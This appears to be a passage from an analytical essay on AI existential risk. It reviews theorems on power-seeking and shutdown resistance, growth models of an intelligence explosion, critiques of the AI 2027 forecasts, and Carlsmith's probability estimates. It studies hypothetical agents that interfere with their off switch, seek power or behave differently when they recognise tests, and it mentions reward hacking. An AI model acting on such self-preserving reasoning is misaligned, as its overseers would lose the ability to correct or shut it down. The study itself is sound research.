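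Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that people have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that had led it to seek those rewards. If so, a developer who thought that training had added a large bonus for shutdown might instead have taught the system to act as if it had one. This is coherent, but it is a claim about what training does to real systems, and counting reward functions cannot confirm it.

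### Counting outcomes, and what follows from them

The figure of 90% also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 81 final states and the hall still leads to nine, 90% of draws favour going to sleep. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could solve the problem by offering their systems a Dreamland. A more sensible reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them alike. This fits agents whose goals concern the outside world, but it replaces counting states with an assumption about what the agent cares about.

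Thorstad's other complaint is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to stay on, and would be seeking power in the theorem's sense.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this makes them dangerous. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that getting rid of humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to preserve its options also need not make them as secure as possible. For example, it might avoid burning a bridge without posting guards on it. Gallow concludes that nobody can derive a dangerous kind of power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what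 agents want. This seems right, but those assumptions may still be true. For example, an AI that saw people only as a threat to its plans might well decide it had more options without them.

### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means that a change of settings can redirect a decision-maker from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and that these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so twice as many orders favour survival. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger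 set.

The theorem covers very different kinds of decision-makers. In one of the paper's examples, a program receives a number from 1 to 6 as its setting. It chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The example shows that the proof requires little of a decision-maker, and that a program can count as "power-seeking" without pursuing anything. The theorem does not apply to a program that chooses death whatever its setting.

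Turner and Tadepalli also discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past deadly traps to collect treasure. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, explores too poorly to ever learn to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures can't redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that better training methods will therefore more often produce agents that seek power.

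This is useful to engineers because it connects the theory to a property of actual training methods. But a method that can redirect an agent towards almost any outcome can also redirect it towards accepting shutdown. The theorem is about the number of settings, and developers choose among them. Turner and Tadepalli list an aligned AI among the cases where their results are no cause for concern.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training. They start from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level in training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent has learned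 one of the goals that fit its training, and that each of these goals is equally likely.

They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to states that it never visited in training. Training does not constrain the rewards for these states, so one can swap them and still have a goal that fits. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely. The agent can then collect repeatedly a reward that it could previously collect only once, so it stays on if it discounts the future only slightly. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, which is again 90% for nine states.

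The figure is the same as in the example without training because the proof assumes that training has no effect on unfamiliar states. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that modern systems do not learn this way. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a language model that would refuse to steal a garden snake would probably refuse to steal an albino one.

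The CoinRun experiment supports him. If all the goals that fit its training had been equally likely, the agent should have headed somewhere arbitrary when the coin moved. Instead it ran to the end of the level, so it had learned something systematic, though not what its designers wanted. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about unintended goals but not to expect them to be random. Krakovna and Kramar do list random choice among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the power-seeking theorems, concedes that their proof replaces one idealisation with another, and that nobody yet knows whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

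### Turner's later reservations

Turner came to doubt how people used his theorem. In 2022 he argued that reward is not necessarily what a trained system tries to obtain. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the point in a footnote, where they admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely for an agent's goals. If Turner is right, a theorem about agents that maximise a reward function does not directly apply to a network trained with that function. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and regrets not listening to a critic who told him so. He thinks better of his 2022 paper with Tadepalli because it has at least some chance of applying to realistic agents.

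In his post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he still worries about people who build AI agents and tell them to carry out large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and the concentration of power and wealth in opaque automated systems and their owners. These concerns do not depend on the theorem. He thinks there is no good evidence for one of the main conclusions others draw from it, that future language models will become an existential risk on their own, without anyone giving them a large-scale task.

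### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the problem from decision theory in a 2024 paper. Thorstad describes the set-up. An agent knows that someone may press a button that shuts it down. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or press the button itself, and these actions change the probability of shutdown. Thornley makes six assumptions:

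- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It likes a higher chance of something better at least as much as a lower chance.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards.
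- It does not care about interfering with the button as such, only about what results.

From these he proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. This is a stronger kind of result than a count of reward functions because it concerns what a particular agent will do.

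Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, and that the chance of shutdown is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and 90% if it presses the button itself. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average, prevention 9.4 and pressing 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. A slight preference for what happens when the button stays unpressed would be enough to produce this behavior, even without any hatred of shutdown or instinct for survival.

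Thorstad's objection begins with the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once Thorstad has asked, it prefers to drop it. Thornley's agent, by contrast, has to decide before anyone has asked it for anything. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

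One change is to the agent's beliefs, because a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. In the example above, suppose the request convinces the agent that staying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster it values at −100, and a 90% chance of the original value of 10. The average value of staying on falls to −1, below the 4 for shutdown, so by Thornley's theorem the agent will press the button. Researchers who study cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about what people want, have proposed solutions to the shutdown problem based on this idea, though others dispute that they always work. The other change concerns the sixth assumption. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same.

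Both parts of this objection assume that the agent cares about the right things. An agent that places no value on people would not treat their request as evidence against its plan. It would learn only that someone is about to press the button, which makes prevention more urgent. When the chance of shutdown rises from 50% to 95%, the value of leaving the button alone falls from 7 to 4.3, while successful interference may still be worth 9.4. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would resist, but thinks someone has to show that developers are likely to build one. He grants that full alignment may be difficult, but writes that his dog does not always do what he wants either and still "will not eat me". People have much less experience with advanced AI than with dogs, so the same reassurance about an AI has to come from evidence about its values.

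Thornley's work suggests a design that engineers can test. If preferences between staying on and shutting down cause the trouble, one remedy is to build an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between shorter and longer games. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Thorstad replies that this remedy makes agents less effective. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and the agent needs the extra time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but an agent with no preference about the game's length presses it only some of the time, and its loss grows with the number of coins it could have collected. Safety engineers can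 debate whether that loss is acceptable, which they could not do if they had only a general warning that shutdown is difficult.

### Tarsney's defence of the thesis

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. One weakness of the theorems about reward functions is that they depend on details of reinforcement learning, such as rewards that add up over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the criticisms seriously but thinks the idea of convergent power-seeking contains an important truth, which he looks for in a more general setting.

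Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. At each point it has a set of available lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is generated by a random process that only has to meet three conditions: it favours no outcome in advance, excludes no range of utility functions, and almost never produces complete indifference. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" precisely in four ways and proves a different result for each.

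| Option A gives more power than option B if A offers | A random agent choosing between them is |
|---|---|
| every lottery that B offers, and others too | more likely to choose A |
| every lottery that B offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| the same as in the first row, but only after some outcomes swap labels | at least as likely to choose A |
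| the same as in the second row, but only after some outcomes swap labels | more likely to choose A |

For example, a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. The same reasoning applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Gallow warned that one can define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivial and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney admits that some of his proofs are elementary, but he points out that they have consequences for what agents will risk. If an option gives more power in the sense of the table's second row, any agent that is not indifferent to everything will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it. This answers Gallow's objection, but it does not establish how large a risk a real system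 would take.

Tarsney also limits his own defence by proving that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict, even weakly, what every random agent will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two options, illustrated here with ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and get the other nine with equal probability. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so predicting the choice requires knowing what kind of agent is choosing.

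Many real choices are like this, because they open some possibilities and close others. A politician who seeks high office, for example, gives up a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power is a better guide to an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would prefer such power to almost every alternative, unless its prospects were already excellent or it had to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world where many people, companies and AI systems hold each other in check, we may be able to predict very little from the fact that power is useful.

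This is the best version of the argument, and it is more modest than much of what people say about instrumental convergence. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, and he allows that their values might make them uninterested in power. He also notes that power for one agent need not mean less for another. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer. But he observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so a defender of the thesis doesn't need to prove that disaster is nearly certain.

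### From proof to prediction

The theorems prove conditional statements. If an agent maximises expected utility and its goals come from a process that treats all outcomes alike, it is more likely to choose an option that adds to the lotteries it already has. If an agent meets Thornley's conditions and prefers the prospect of staying on, it will interfere with its off switch.

Whether a particular AI system meets the conditions is a factual question. Developers would need to know whether training gives it goals stable enough to guide its choices across situations, how much weight it gives to human instructions when they conflict with finishing a task, and whether it behaves the same way in circumstances unlike its training. Experimenters can study parts of this by giving a trained system a task and then announcing that they will shut it down. They could also vary what the system would lose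 by stopping, to try to estimate roughly the quantity that the bonus in the shutdown example represents. A system that always complied in such tests might still behave differently outside them if it could tell that they were tests, so good results would lower the risk without removing it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires more than resistance to being switched off. The system would also have to be severely misaligned, have plans that conflict with people's control over their future, and have a realistic chance of success. Tarsney's argument is strongest when an AI could gain near-absolute power. Whether any AI could get that far ahead of everyone else depends largely on how quickly AI can improve AI.

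## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Good thought it obvious that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. The standard equation, which researchers adapted from the economics of growth, gives an explosion for some values of its parameters and a slowdown for others:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, usually measured as efficiency. If new software needs half the computing power for the same performance, A has doubled.
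- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research effort, such as the number of equally skilled researchers.
- λ (lambda) shows how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so economists usually expect λ to be below 1.
- β (beta) shows how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.
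- c is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · L^λ / A^β. With a fixed team, this rate falls whenever β is above 0. A company has to keep hiring to hold it steady, and each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of software quality.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up research more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down, so the growth rate rises. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls. At exactly 1, the software improves by the same percentage every year.

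Solving the equation shows that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives two cases with β = 1, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
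| Time until A becomes infinite | 7.7 years | never |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the first case the equation must eventually stop being accurate, for example when the software is nearly as good as the hardware allows. In the second case the software still improves a thousandfold and could become just as dangerous, but people would have much longer to react.

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, as before, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times.

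The assumption that AI does all the research also matters a great deal. If a fixed number of people remain essential, so that L grows with the square root of A, progress accelerates only when λ/β is above 2.

### Whether software quality is one quantity

A can be measured as efficiency, but its value then depends on the task. A new training method might halve the computing power needed for mathematics problems and do nothing for long projects. The old software could not have matched some new abilities with any amount of computing power, so the efficiency gain for those abilities can't be calculated.

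Researchers therefore often use other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 tests into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Neither measure is A itself, and progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. A rise from 150 to 160 on an index may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170.

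Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But a new kind of model can cause acceleration without AI doing any of the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

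### How researchers estimate λ and β

Estimating λ on its own would require changing the number of researchers while holding everything else fixed, which no company has done on a useful scale. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data instead. If software quality doubled twelve times while research effort doubled ten times, both at a steady pace, λ/β is 1.2.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio, with a central value of 1.2. They guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Their range covers both columns of the table above and extends well beyond them, so the historical data don't show whether an explosion would happen.

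Critics have misread the same history in the other direction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that each improvement should take less effort during an intelligence explosion, whereas AI companies spend more and more. But the equation allows an explosion even when each improvement takes more effort. When λ is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research effort as the last but less time, because twice as many AI researchers do the work. El Louadi also points to yearly gains on MMLU, an exam-style test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. No system can score more than 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

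### Whether scarce computing power blocks the effect

Automated researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, since many ideas in AI can be judged only by training a model. If experiments are the bottleneck in research, a million extra automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important at first, and the number of AI researchers then grows without limit while computing power stays the same.

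| σ | Fastest possible research, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | no faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it will buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. Whitfill and Wu first counted computing power and estimated σ at about 2.6, which would mean no bottleneck. They then counted how many experiments each company could run at the scale of the largest current models. Those models keep growing, so the same chips can run fewer such experiments, and on this count σ was close to zero, which would block the explosion.

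The right count depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. Davidson, writing for Forethought, has argued that they often do, that better software reduces the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully. Each claim is plausible, but data from four companies over eleven years are not enough to confirm or refute them.

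### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) questions the strong claim that self-improving AI will get better at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. His reasons include bottlenecks, physical limits, and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas. As an example of the last, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

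The example shows that β is above 0, but not that λ/β is below 1. Over about four decades, research effort grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly 20 times, or about once every two years. That puts λ/β at about 5. If chips had been able to design better chips at that ratio, with no other constraints, progress would have accelerated enormously. But the need for ever more expensive factories would probably have limited it, so Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger than his argument about ideas.

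Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to treat a thousandfold rise in A as a thousandfold rise in intelligence. It doesn't show that AI research would slow down, because that depends on how much useful research the better software can do. Physical limits will certainly end any explosion, but his argument doesn't show that they would do so at a harmless level.

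### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known attempt to put dates on these ideas is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

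The simpler of its two methods has four steps:

1. Start with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, doubling every 4.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.
3. Extend the trend to that point, either with a constant doubling time or with each doubling 10% shorter than the last.
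4. Bring the date forward to allow for the help that AI gives to AI research along the way.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, checks the equations and the code and mainly criticizes the 10% in the third step. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026. On the curve itself, the time horizon would take 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes and one more month to become infinite.

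This is the same kind of runaway growth as in the equation with λ/β above 1, but the cause is different. In the equation, doublings get shorter because AI does the research. In the *AI 2027* model, the 10% did not depend on AI doing research, and the fourth step added that effect on top. Even the curve that *AI 2027* called "exponential" was therefore faster than exponential.

The model also fitted the data poorly. titotal ran it backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. METR had only 11 data points, and two three-parameter curves fitted them almost equally well, although one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. Depending on which of six curves is used, each with a plausible story behind it, the superhuman coder could arrive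 within a year, in ten years or never.

The second method was supposed to start from scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The authors fitted a curve to those scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters chose themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the chosen dates appeared in a table, but still thought the description misled readers. This criticism seems fair. Forecasts can legitimately use personal judgement, but readers need to know which numbers come from data.

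### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors. A bug in the calculation of research speed-ups had made the forecast nine months too early and caused much of the poor fit to the past. The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

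The group still holds that doublings get shorter, and now thinks it should have given the idea more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. If software can reach that point with finite progress, the curve must eventually bend upwards. The argument works for this definition of a time horizon, but it does not show when the bend begins or why each doubling should be 10% shorter.

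The group also defended publishing an uncertain model. It argued that people have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that the alternative to modelling is "vibes". This is a reasonable defence of making models, but it's less convincing as a defence of giving a date precise to the month, when reasonable changes to the curve can move that date by years. In its reply, the group agreed with titotal about how many curves fit the data.

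Its later forecasts have moved in both directions, partly because the milestones changed.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's median for a superhuman coder: August 2027 |
| After the corrections | the same median: November 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid-2028, brought forward from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029: 50% |
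| November 2026 | all the authors: a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that the company would rather keep than its whole human research staff, even if that staff were the best in the world.

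The group also checked the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder and people disagree about the shape of the curve. Both problems were among titotal's main points. The three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

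### The evidence behind the November 2026 forecast

The biggest reason for the new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

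Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

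Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Unreleased models also make a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

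Anthropic's statements were slightly more cautious than METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

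In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's two estimates together to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. A 1.7-fold rise in researchers' productivity would have a smaller effect, speeding up progress only about 1.5 times if λ were 0.8, and less if computing power were scarce. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

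Lifland and colleagues' full model predicted this evidence poorly. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027. This method is legitimate if the model is sound and the outcome was just unlikely, but such a large miss is also a reason to doubt the model. The extrapolations are less open to this objection, but most of them rely on data from the same company, so they are not independent confirmations.

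Even so, the evidence is much better than it was in 2025, when El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. An outside evaluator has now measured a faster pace at a company where AI does a large share of the work. This is not yet the process Good described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says "we are not there yet".

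### What Google DeepMind reported

The first finding on AI research in Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration". The report adds that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved.

In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement had played a major part in Gemini's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power DeepMind uses to develop its next models.

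These statements could both be true. When β is above 0, a company needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace. AI could be supplying that extra effort, which would make it a major cause of progress even though the pace isn't increasing. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered, and he evidently used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Anthropic does.

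The lack of acceleration doesn't seem to have hurt Google's models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's public index in October and was closer to the leading models than any Google model had been since February. This is weak evidence against the view that Anthropic is pulling away, although public scores leave out the unreleased models that METR's estimate partly depends on.

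### What measurement would separate the two views

Testing whether λ/β is above 1 requires measuring how the pace of progress changes after an initial speedup. A doubling of speed is not enough evidence by itself. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 2.4 and λ is 0.8, progress runs twice as fast at first and then slows as improvements become harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research, progress now runs at twice its old rate, and the company adds no chips or staff. With β = 1, three more doublings of software quality would raise the rate of progress to about 3 times the old rate if λ is 1.2, and reduce it to about 1.3 times if λ is 0.8. An evaluator could tell these two outcomes apart even with fairly crude measurements.

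Real companies keep buying chips, and people still do part of the research, so evaluators would have to separate these effects from the effect of AI. They could give the same tests to unreleased models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, date each model by when its training finished, and record the computing power and staff used to develop it. A company could also randomly assign similar projects to teams with its newest AI and teams with last year's, giving every team the same number of chips. The difference in results would show how much the newer AI speeds up research. Repeating the experiment with fewer and more chips would show whether computing power limits the AI researchers.

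METR has seen some of the necessary data at Anthropic, including figures on training compute and staff, but the public has not. Todd suggests that outsiders could watch the price of computing power as a cruder sign, since it should rise if software is improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. A surge in ordinary demand for AI would also raise the price.

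## Numerical estimates of the probability of catastrophe

A person's P(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Most people give theirs without explaining how they reached it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his full reasoning, so critics can say which part they reject.

### Carlsmith's six premises

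*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

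| Premise | Probability | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might be enough |
| APS systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Developers don't directly control or understand a system's objectives, but ordinary testing should catch many problems |
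| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Careless developers will put pressure on the others, though smaller accidents should give some warning |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The world might still recover, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about it much but considered it very likely |

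Multiplying all six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, for example if someone builds such a system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs of 40%. Raising both to 60% gives 11.6%, more than twice as much, and it is hard to think of evidence available in 2021 that would have shown 40% to be right and 60% wrong. Carlsmith openly acknowledges this uncertainty. His own low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

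In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. AI has advanced so much since then that many readers would now put the first two premises close to 100%. His original figures for the other four multiply to 9.9%, so a reader who kept them could nearly double his original estimate without being more pessimistic about alignment. There may also be less time to solve alignment. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for the alignment premise, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

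Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the evidence for the middle of this argument and called it "concerning but inconclusive". She found many clear examples of reward hacking but few of systems learning the wrong goal. The case for power-seeking rested mostly on conceptual arguments and theorems like Turner's. One researcher she interviewed gave conceptual arguments 60% of the weight and examples 40%, and admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". All six interviewees worked on existential risk and none was a sceptic, so even sympathetic experts did not think the inputs came from measurement.

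### Whether more steps give a lower answer

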